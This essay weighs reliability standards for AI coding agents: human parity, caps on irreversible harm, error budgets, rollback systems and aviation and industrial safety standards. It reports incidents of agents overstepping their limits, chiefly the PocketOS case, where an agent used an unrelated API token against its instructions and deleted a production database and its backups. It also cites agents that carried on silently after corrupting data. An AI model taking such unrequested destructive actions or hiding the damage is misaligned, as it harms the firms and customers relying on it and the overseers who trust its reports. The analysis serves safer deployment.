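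Incident counts look much worse for AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites a 2026 Faros AI report covering about 22,000 developers over two years, in which the probability of a production incident per merged change more than tripled. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the rise may have causes other than AI. Still, incidents are closer than reverts to what a firm cares about, and DORA also found that AI adoption is associated with less stable delivery. The independent studies make it fairly likely that merged code from the better agents is about as safe to keep as human code, but they don't establish whether it causes as few incidents.

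All of these studies cover merged code. None of them counts the commands an agent runs on a live system while working, and commands of that kind destroyed the database in GitLab's case. For that kind of harm, there is no human error rate and no direct comparison between humans and agents.

### The case for accepting human error rates

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for parity. Every firm that gives an engineer the production password accepts some risk that the engineer will wipe the database. Customers accept it too, at least tacitly, when they sign up. A firm that accepts this risk from a person would need a reason to refuse the same risk from a program.

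A stricter bar also has a price. Suppose that the example firm employs 100 engineers as well as its 100 agents, that the engineers do 50,000 comparable tasks a year, and that in the past ten years they have irreversibly lost production data once. That is one loss in 500,000 tasks. An agent with the same rate is worth using, on average, as long as a loss costs less than 500,000 tasks are worth:

break-even cost of one loss = value of a task ÷ loss rate per task

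If each task is worth $20 after expenses, the break-even cost is $20 × 500,000, or $10 million. Suppose a loss costs $1 million. The firm's agents do $10 million of work a year and cause one loss on average. If the firm waited a year for an agent ten times safer, it would avoid $900,000 of expected loss but give up $10 million of work.

This calculation may not hold, because the firm collects the $10 million while its customers bear part of the cost of lost data. Unless the firm compensates them in full, the $1 million leaves out some of the harm. The calculation also assumes that the firm can survive the loss.

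The argument from what society already accepts is weaker than the argument from benefits. People put up with human error partly because, until recently, only humans could do the work. Customers who tolerated one lost database in a decade because they had no choice haven't agreed to accept the same rate from a machine that its developer could improve.

### The same rate on ten times the work

The firm's agents do 500,000 tasks a year, ten times as many as its engineers. If the agents matched the engineers' error rate per task, they would make ten times as many errors a year, so matching the engineers' yearly total would require a tenth of that rate.

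| | Tasks per year | Rate of irreversible loss | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 tasks | One in ten years |
| Agents, parity per task | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 tasks | One a year |
| Agents, parity per year | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 tasks | One in ten years |

An owner who hears that the agents are "as safe as our engineers" will probably imagine one loss in ten years. Under parity per task, the firm should expect ten losses in that time. Parity per year requires the agents to be ten times as reliable as the engineers on each task. The required rate of 1 in 5 million equals the limit the owners set earlier only because their tolerance happens to match their engineers' record.

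Defenders of parity per task can point out that nobody applies the per-year rule to people. If the firm grew to 1,000 engineers, it would do 500,000 tasks a year and lose data about once a year, and few would say that each engineer must now be ten times as careful. But a firm of 1,000 engineers would usually have better backups and tighter permissions than a firm of 100, because its owners would not accept a loss every year. A firm that adds 100 agents in an afternoon may not have had time to build these protections.

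Whether parity is enough depends largely on whether someone else would have done the extra 450,000 tasks. If other people would have done them, at a contractor for example, the agents only move an existing risk into the firm, and parity per task leaves the world no worse off. If nobody would have done them, the extra losses are new harm, which the value of the extra work has to justify. He and colleagues found that their company's added output contained proportionally more features and bug fixes than before, which suggests that developers were not just padding the count, but the researchers could not measure how much the added code accomplished.

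The per-task error rate is the fairer way to compare a person and an agent on one job. But the effect on the firm and its customers depends on the total number of errors in a year, so the firm should use that total to decide how many agents to run.

### Copies of a model can fail together

The table gives averages, which don't show how losses cluster. Engineers differ in their habits and in the gaps in their knowledge, but agents running on one model share the same learned habits, so a situation that makes one agent fail may make them all fail.

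If agents meet the parity rate per task, the firm expects one loss a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that every loss comes from one shared flaw. About once a decade, something triggers the flaw, such as an update to a cloud tool that changes what a familiar command does, and ten agents each lose a database before anyone reacts. The average is still one loss a year, but the chance of ten or more in a given year is nearly 10%.

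Statisticians express the same effect with a formula for the variance of a total. If each of *n* agents has a yearly number of losses with variance σ², and any two agents' numbers have correlation ρ, then

variance of the total = *n*σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is almost 11 times what it would be if they were independent, so the typical swing around the average is about 3.3 times as large. Clustered losses are also worse than the same number spread over a decade, because the people who restore databases can only work on a limited number at once. A cluster could also affect many firms, since thousands of others may be running the same model.

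Agents can also fail together by influencing each other, as hundreds of them did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Human errors are less independent than this comparison assumes. Engineers learn from the same manuals and copy the same snippets of code, and at Atlassian a script turned a single misunderstanding between two teams into 883 deletions. Copies of a model don't always fail together either. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same model given the same task often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Sharing one model also has an advantage, because correcting a flaw once fixes it in every copy, whereas a hundred engineers have to learn the lesson separately.

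However, that advantage comes only after the first failures, and an update that removes one flaw from every copy can introduce another into every copy. A firm can reduce the problem by running more than one model and by giving an updated model to a few agents before the rest. When agents are said to match human error rates, the firm should also ask how many of them could fail for the same reason on the same day, because a per-task error rate doesn't include that information.

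### The worst case and unfamiliar errors

An agent can match people on average and still be much worse in rare situations. alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, uses this to explain why self-driving cars had made such slow progress while image and text generators improved so fast. Benchmarks mostly judge a model by its average performance, but a driver has to avoid the one decision that kills somebody. The post estimates how well people do this from two numbers, about one death per 100 million miles driven in the United States and an assumed 100 decisions per mile:

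1 death ÷ (100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile) = 1 in 10,000,000,000 decisions

The highest reliability the post cites for a language model is about 99.997%, or one failure in roughly 33,000 outputs, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, achieved in a text-generation project. By these figures, people were about five orders of magnitude more reliable.

The post's death rate is consistent with official US figures, which run from about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles for recent years. But its conversion to a percentage has one nine too many, since one in 10 billion corresponds to a reliability of 99.99999999%. The same error appears in its figures for airline pilots and for soldiers handling firearms.

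The less certain input is the 100 decisions per mile, which nobody has measured. With the same number of deaths, drivers would have a failure rate of one in a billion if they made ten decisions per mile, and one in 100 billion if they made 1,000. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. Counting every command instead of every task would make the example firm's engineers look more reliable in the same way. Comparing failure rates per mile or per task avoids this problem.

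The post's picture of AI is also dated, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities and language models have improved enormously since 2022. But its point about averages still holds, and some evidence from software supports it. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and people's pull requests aimed at making programs run faster. The typical effect on code complexity was about the same, and agents increased complexity about as often as people did (40% against 42%), but some of the agents' increases were much larger. These agents would have passed a test that compared only their median with people's, despite the outliers. Brooker, the Amazon engineer quoted earlier, argues that the bad end of the distribution gets far less attention than the good end and probably matters more to anyone with real customers.

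Agents may also fail in ways that the people around them don't expect. Another of alyssavance's readers, dadadarren, suggested that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make, so replacing the person without changing the job would cause problems. In driving, for example, a century of work on roads and vehicles has gone into making human mistakes survivable. Software firms have similar safeguards, such as a prompt that asks for the name of a database before deleting it. Typing the name makes a tired engineer look at it, but an agent can supply the name instantly and still be wrong.

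*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java and found that the two kinds of code tend to have different defects. People wrote more complicated code with more maintainability problems. The AI models wrote simpler, more repetitive code that was more likely to contain leftover debugging commands and had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The models studied, which included ChatGPT and DeepSeek-Coder, are well behind today's agents, which may not have the same weaknesses. Still, the study shows that an AI model and a human can produce similar numbers of defects while one of them produces more serious security vulnerabilities.

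Unfamiliar errors are not necessarily worse. Agents don't get tired, and they presumably avoid some mistakes that engineers often make. Their errors also become more familiar as firms see more incidents and build safeguards against them. Until then, a firm that wants agents to be as reliable as its engineers should compare their failure rates separately at each level of severity.

### Can a firm rely on an agent that it cannot punish?

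An engineer who reads customers' data without permission can lose his job and, in a serious case, go to prison. Some people conclude that an agent should meet a higher bar than a person, because it has no job or liberty to lose and so lacks one of the deterrents that keep people within their authority.

The missing threat of punishment probably matters little for honest mistakes. The GitLab engineer did not need that threat to want the database intact. Many software companies avoid blaming individuals after an outage so that staff will report what happened. An employer normally pays for damage its staff do by accident, and Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot said. A firm that is liable for its agents' mistakes has the same reason to prevent them as it has to prevent its staff's, and it can try to negotiate a contract under which the agent's developer shares the cost.

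Deterrence matters more for deliberate overreach, for which there is no human rate to compare with. When a reader brought up pilots who crash their planes on purpose, alyssavance put deliberate killing in the same category as misalignment, not error. Wikipedia listed eight such cases on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them ambiguous, out of about a billion flights, or about one in 125 million.

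This suggests that trained professionals very rarely set out to cause a disaster. But it is weak evidence of how often engineers bend a rule to finish a job, which is closer to what an overeager agent does. Engineers who bend rules also tend to know which ones their colleagues bend and which ones they could be fired for breaking. An agent has to infer this from its training and instructions. Without the threat of firing, the firm has to rely more on permissions that make forbidden actions impossible. This is a reason to require more of the system around the agent, but only an indirect reason to require a lower failure rate from the agent.

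### Which human engineer should the agent match?

"A human engineer" could mean an average one, a careful one or a new hire. ArthurB objected to the driving figures partly because the death rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. He thought a self-driving car should have to match a rested driver who is watching the road. Another reader, Douglas_Knight, replied that the average is what counts if machines replace everybody, because removing drunk drivers is part of the benefit. If machines replace only taxi drivers, they should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober.

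The choice can matter a great deal when a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose that 90 of the firm's engineers each lose data about once in a million tasks and the other ten about once in 91,000. The average is one in 500,000, but the 90 lose data half as often as that, and the other ten cause more than half of the losses. An agent that matched the average would reduce the risk on the ten careless engineers' tasks but double it on everybody else's. Differences between teams may be larger. In DORA's survey, some respondents put their change failure rate below 2% and others above 64%.

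Douglas_Knight's reasoning carries over well to software. An agent should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the task with the same access. For a change to a test page, that might be a new hire, but few firms give a new hire unsupervised use of the production password. An agent that holds the password should therefore match the experienced engineers who hold it now, including in the care they take when they know a command is dangerous.

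Firms that want this comparison can't put it off for long. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored work went from almost nothing to about 90% of pull requests in little more than a year. A firm like that no longer has purely human work to measure, so it would have to use records from before it adopted agents. If it kept updating the baseline, it would be comparing agents with engineers who mostly use agents, and the standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

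Even a long record may contain too few losses to be useful. The example firm's engineers lost data once in 500,000 tasks over ten years. With only one loss, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 1 in 20 million tasks to about 1 in 90,000, a more than 200-fold difference. An agent could therefore appear to match the engineers while plausibly being far safer or far more dangerous than they are.

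The firm can compare agents with engineers much more easily on ordinary failures. If each of the engineers' 50,000 tasks led to one change and 10% of those changes failed, the firm would have 5,000 human failures a year to compare with the agents' record, enough to notice even a small difference. Matching the engineers' failure rate is a practical standard for these failures, which are frequent and mostly repairable. The owners can't derive an acceptable rate of database loss from the engineers' record, so they will have to choose one on other grounds.

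## Should the standard be a limit on irreversible harm?

Under the harm-limit standard, the example firm's owners choose the permitted rate of irreversible harm, which they set at one production loss in ten years, or 1 in 5,000,000 tasks. They can do this without knowing how often engineers cause such losses, but they need to know which events count as irreversible. With software, that often depends on whether anyone kept a copy and how soon somebody noticed the damage.

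### What counts as irreversible

Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it with a reasonable amount of money and effort. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

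A deleted database can meet these conditions if the firm holds a copy that the deletion could not reach. Without such a copy, the same command destroys the data permanently. Even with one, the firm loses whatever changed after the copy was made, as when GitLab lost six hours of its users' work.

A leak can't be undone, because an outsider has already seen the secret. A firm can cancel a leaked password and issue a new one, which limits the harm to whatever the outsider did before then. It has no such remedy for leaked medical records.

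A published package, a bundle of code that other developers download, is similar. If an agent publishes one with a dangerous fault, the firm can withdraw it, but developers who have already downloaded it keep their copies and may have run them. A mistaken payment is often easier to correct, since the recipient may return the money. But Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't prove all the consequences are limited. For example, a customer whose account an agent wrongly emptied may have missed a rent payment before the money was returned.

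Damage to a third party is usually the hardest to reverse. If an agent wipes another company's server, the firm that runs the agent has neither a copy of the data nor the authority to restore it, so it can only offer help and money.

Even when a good copy exists, it may not last. The firm can recover only if

time until someone notices the harm < time for which a good copy survives

Suppose a cloud provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer can restore it the next morning. If the agent deletes it at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data can no longer be restored.

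*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. People are more likely to write about a disaster than a file they quickly restored, so the share of permanent losses among all mistakes is probably lower than 40%. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

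### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day, gives the fullest account.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

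To do that, it needed an API token, a password that lets a program give commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database.

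Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy that PocketOS could still reach was three months old. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime he restored the old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

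The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one fits the facts. The agent was overeager, since nobody had asked for a deletion, and it was also mistaken about what the volume contained.

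PocketOS almost certainly got its data back, though accounts differ. Crane, who had been attacking Railway in public and had no reason to exaggerate its success, wrote on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes that post and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer is "back up with all their data", though Railway has an interest in saying so. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but it relies on Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which relies on a post Crane wrote before the recovery.

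Abdelwahab also explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The data therefore appeared lost to Crane, although Railway could tell that it wasn't. PocketOS met the condition that a full copy exist, but not the condition that it be able to restore the copy itself. If the company had been counting irreversible data losses, it would have recorded one on Saturday and removed it by Monday, even though restoring the data could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

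### Which change would have made the error harmless?

Suppose the agent had made the same mistake, but PocketOS or Railway had changed one thing beforehand. Stronger instructions would probably not have been enough, since the agent already had instructions against destructive commands. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have worked if the owner had read the message carefully.

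A narrower token is a more promising change. Crane wrote that Railway offered no such tokens, while Abdelwahab says that Railway had tokens limited to one project or one environment but didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits might not have prevented the deletion, because if Crane needed the token to manage domains for the live service, one limited to production could still have deleted the production volume. He needed a token limited by type of action, so that it could change domains but not delete storage.

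If PocketOS had kept its own recent backup somewhere else, it would have lost perhaps a day's records instead of three months' worth. The rental firms would still have had an outage while someone restored the backup.

The most helpful change would have been to delay deletions sent by programs, which took effect at once. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through its website, and the user could cancel during that time. With the same delay for programs, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes, and the rental firms might not have noticed. Railway has since added this delay.

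A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped in a case from July 2026, because no volume was deleted. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports the case from a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and named the live database as the scratch copy. The tool empties its scratch copy before it starts, so it reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. A separate backup would have limited the damage in both cases, although restoring it would have been slower than cancelling a deletion.

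### Minimising expected loss or capping the worst events

Once the owners know which failures they are counting, they can use the counts to choose an agent in two ways. They can add up the expected harm from every kind of failure and choose the agent with the smallest total. Or they can set a hard limit on how often the worst kind may happen and compare expected harm only among the agents that stay within it.

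These rules can favour different agents. Suppose the example firm is choosing between two agents that do the same work. As before, a repairable failure costs $1,000 and an irreversible loss costs $1 million.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable failures per year | 600 | 100 |
| Irreversible losses | One in 20 years | One in 5 years |
| Expected cost per year | $600,000 + $50,000 = $650,000 | $100,000 + $200,000 = $300,000 |
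| Chance of an irreversible loss within ten years | 39% | 86% |

A firm that minimised expected loss would choose agent B and save $350,000 a year. The owners' cap of one loss in ten years rules out agent B, so they would have to choose agent A.

Someone who prefers to minimise expected loss could reply that the firm has underestimated the cost of losing a database. Agent A costs $500,000 a year more in repairs and prevents 0.15 irreversible losses a year, so it is worth choosing if each loss costs more than about $3.3 million. The true cost may well be higher if a loss would bankrupt the firm or cause its customers harm that the firm never pays for. In that case, minimising expected loss would lead the firm to choose agent A without any cap on irreversible losses.

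This is correct in principle, but the firm would have to estimate the average cost of an event it has rarely or never seen, and that average may depend almost entirely on the worst cases.

### Why past losses are a poor guide to the average

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few rare events make up a large part of the total. Suppose that 1,000 accidents caused by agents cost the following amounts:

| Cost of each accident | Number of accidents | Total cost |
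|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | $900,000 |
| $10,000 | 90 | $900,000 |
| $100,000 | 9 | $900,000 |
| $10 million | 1 | $10,000,000 |

The average is $12,700, and a single $10 million accident accounts for 79% of the total. A firm that has had 100 accidents has about a 90% chance of never having had one that large. Even with excellent records, it would typically put the average at about $2,700, about a fifth of the true figure.

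Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

(*m* ÷ *x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, the costliest 1% of accidents make up 10% of the total cost. With α = 1.1, they make up about 66%. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the average of a growing record never settles down. No published study seems to have estimated α for accidents caused by agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that accident reports seldom come with a count of the tasks that went well. They want benchmarks to report severity and extreme cases rather than averages.

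Rare catastrophes are also why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would have an excellent average score. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so better scores elsewhere cannot offset any worsening in their safety measures.

Their separate safety score doesn't entirely escape the problem, because it multiplies the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of those breaches. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and the most serious kind has a severity of 1. An agent with minor breaches in 4% of tasks scores

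1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

and an agent with the most serious breaches in 1% of tasks scores

1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

Few owners would consider these agents equally safe. On this scale, a destroyed database counts as at most four times as bad as a minor breach.

To apply a cap, the firm only has to recognise events that belong in the worst class and keep them rare, without knowing the average cost of a catastrophe. The rule is cruder, since a loss just below the line doesn't count at all, and a $100 million loss counts the same as a $1 million one. But the firm can check more easily whether it is following the rule.

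### Error budgets for failures that can be repaired

For failures that engineers can repair, software companies already have a more flexible rule. Google's book on site reliability engineering describes an error budget. A team decides how reliable its service should be, for example available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is its budget for failure. While any budget remains, the team can release new features and take risks. Once the budget is used up, the team stops most releases and works on reliability.

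The example firm could do the same with its agents. If each task produces one change and the owners accept that 10% of changes fail, the agents are allowed about 4,200 failed changes a month. If they reach that limit by the 20th, the firm could require a person to approve every deployment for the rest of the month. The rule works because failed changes are frequent enough for the count to be informative, and because someone can repair each one.

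An error budget does not work for losses that nobody can repair. If the limit is one lost database in ten years, the monthly budget is less than a hundredth of a database. The first loss uses up the whole ten years' budget, and freezing releases afterwards doesn't bring the data back. A team is also supposed to treat unspent budget as room to take risks, but ten years without a loss don't make it acceptable to lose a database. The firm could instead keep a budget for near misses, such as mistaken deletions that an engineer cancelled in time. These happen more often, and a rise in them would alert the owners before they lost anything.

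### Undo, snapshots and delayed deletion

A cap on irreversible harm doesn't have to be met by the agent alone:

irreversible losses per task = severe failures per task × share that nobody can undo in time

If engineers can't undo any severe failures, the example firm's agents may cause one in no more than 1 in 5 million tasks. If engineers can undo 99% of them, the same limit on irreversible harm allows a severe failure in 1 in 50,000 tasks. If they can undo only 60%, as in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, it allows 1 in 2 million. The firm must measure the share it can undo on failures that resemble its own, because a single command can destroy both the data and the backup, as seems to have happened at PocketOS.

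Researchers have done little work on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects on the outside world, such as payments.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, one of the more complete systems. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer, so the agent sees its own edits while the user's real files stay unchanged. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent cannot apply them itself. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it lets the agent open sensitive files.

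In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

Snapshots can also add little to an agent's running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's workspace after every tool call. It added 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% on 16 software-building tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for a method that saved a full copy each time. The undo step also takes little time. In tests of *Cordon* (2026), which groups an agent's tool calls so that the system can discard them together, the undo step took 2.9% of the recovery time. Most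 of the rest was spent running the step that failed and checking, after the rollback, that the task could continue.

Undoing a mistake is harder when the good work that followed it must be kept. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on changes that agents had made to the software that runs them. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it also erased later changes that should have been kept. A more selective method succeeded in 81% of cases when the later change affected a different part of the system, but in only 44% when both changes affected the same part. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with ordinary files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but deleted a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the mistake, and left the conflict for a person to settle if they overlapped with it.

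All of these results come from small tests on files, databases and program state that the tester controlled. Nobody seems to have measured how much data a 48-hour delay saves at a cloud provider, although the delay is the simplest of these protections and would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption.

### Objections to a harm limit

A rule against irreversible actions won't work if the agent has to decide which actions are irreversible, because agents get this wrong. The PocketOS agent guessed, and the agent in July emptied a live database with what looked like a harmless comparison. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one record. When the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other match in 63% of runs, too late for the user to choose.

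People don't find the classification easy either. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. When one of them later reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. Much of the disagreement was about who could restore the data and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

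The firm can rely less on these judgements by building the protection into the storage system, where it applies whatever the agent believes. If the system delays every deletion, nobody has to recognise the dangerous one. For actions that no system can delay or reverse, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as being at the most dangerous level. This will produce some unnecessary questions, but that is safer than underestimating a tool's danger.

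Silent corruption is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent introduces a small error into customers' invoices and the firm keeps daily backups for 30 days. If nobody notices for 31 days, every backup contains the error. This kind of damage may be at least as common as deletion. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 44% of harmful operations were writes, such as overwriting a file with invented data, and 39% were deletions. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

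The firm can keep some backups for much longer and regularly check that its totals still add up. It should also count corruption as irreversible whenever it finds the error too late to restore clean data. If it counted only deletions, it would meet its cap even as corruption slowly made its records useless.

A cap on irreversible harm also doesn't limit small, repairable failures. If 10% of the example firm's 500,000 tasks lead to a failed change and each costs $100 to repair, repairs cost $5 million a year. One $1 million loss in ten years costs an average of $100,000 a year, a fiftieth as much. A firm that looked only at the cap could approve an agent whose repairs cost half of the $10 million its work was worth. The firm needs an error budget for repairable failures as well as a cap on irreversible ones, and it should reject an agent that fails either test.

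Finally, caution has drawbacks. Waghmare and Sufi applied a cautious policy to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on simulated office and customer-service tasks. The policy required approval for any action that couldn't be relied on to be exactly reversible. It would have led to 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the example firm would have to answer nearly 800,000 requests a year. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the actions were private file edits that a copy could restore. Delaying deletion can also be a problem, since a customer who asks a company to erase personal data may not want it kept for another two days.

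These costs are a reason to reserve the strictest controls for the few actions that could cause irreversible harm, and to let agents work freely where their actions can be reliably undone. But if the firm can meet the existing cap by improving its backups, the costs don't justify loosening it. Waiting a year for a safer agent would cost the firm $10 million of work, while keeping a second copy of its database where the agents can't reach it would almost certainly cost far less.

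## What would the standards for safety-critical software require?

The example firm's owners based their limit of one irreversible loss in ten years on how much loss they could accept. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have set limits like this for decades. They also have rules about the evidence a builder must produce before anyone relies on a system. The assurance standard would extend those rules to software agents.

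### How aviation ranks failures

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts the possible failures of a large aircraft's systems by how severe their effects are. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
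|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where one in a billion comes from. The overall objective is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the total:

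1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

A low enough number doesn't settle the matter. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. And it worries about failures that nobody notices, such as a standby system that has quietly stopped working. One way for a manufacturer to deal with these is to limit how long they can stay hidden, so that

failure rate × time the failure can stay hidden ≤ 1/1,000

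Both rules make sense for software firms. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the database and every recent backup the company could reach, so its set-up would have failed the single-failure rule. GitLab's broken backups were hidden failures. If a firm's backup system silently stops working about once in ten years, the formula implies that someone should check it every three or four days.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

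DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, so the table does not imply that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Unlike a valve, which wears out at a rate engineers can measure, software fails whenever it meets conditions that expose a mistake in its design, and nobody knows beforehand how often those conditions will arise. The FAA accepts that testing cannot find every such mistake in a complex system, because engineers may be unable to list all the system's states or to run that many tests. It allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance instead, which means working in a disciplined way that makes mistakes less likely. The FAA expects more discipline when a failure could have worse effects.

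According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the guidance in DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The objectives are most demanding for Level A software, and none apply to Level E software, which cannot affect safety.

In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At level D, the argument's two main steps are that the requirements faithfully express what the aircraft needs from the software and that the finished program meets those requirements. The argument also assumes that a separate safety process has already identified the hazards and turned them into requirements. DO-178C is therefore a way to show that software meets its requirements, and it relies on that separate process to make sure the requirements are safe.

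Holloway and Graydon also found that neither the standard nor its supporting material explains why meeting certain objectives is enough, so in those places they could only assert that it was. Much of the confidence in DO-178C presumably comes from aviation's good safety record instead, and a firm that copied the paperwork for its agents would not have that record.

### The four integrity levels of IEC 61508

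IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, does use failure rates, which it applies to safety functions. In a chemical plant, for example, an ordinary control system controls the pressure in a reactor, and a separate safety function closes a valve if the pressure gets too high. The plant's engineers give that function one of four safety integrity levels, depending on how much it has to reduce the risk.

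The standard has one scale for functions that are needed less than once a year on average and another for functions that are needed more often or all the time. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives both:

| Integrity level | Needed less than once a year: probability of failure per demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
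|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are easy to confuse. "Level 2" can describe a function that fails up to once in 100 demands or one that fails up to once in a million hours. The columns correspond because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If a function is needed once a year and fails once in 1,000 demands, it fails to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years, or roughly once in 10 million hours.

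Each level also comes with rules for building the function, which get stricter as the level rises. Lundteigen notes that engineers would learn little from the numbers alone about how to write the software, and that the numbers don't cover some kinds of failure. At every level, the standard highly recommends programming languages that avoid features such as pointers and recursion, because these make a program hard to check. In safety programs for one ABB industrial controller, engineers using the Structured Text language can't write loops.

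### The example firm on these scales

The firm's limit is 1 irreversible loss in 5,000,000 one-hour tasks, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in level 2. If the agent instead matched the engineers' loss rate per task, 1 in 500,000, its rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in level 1.

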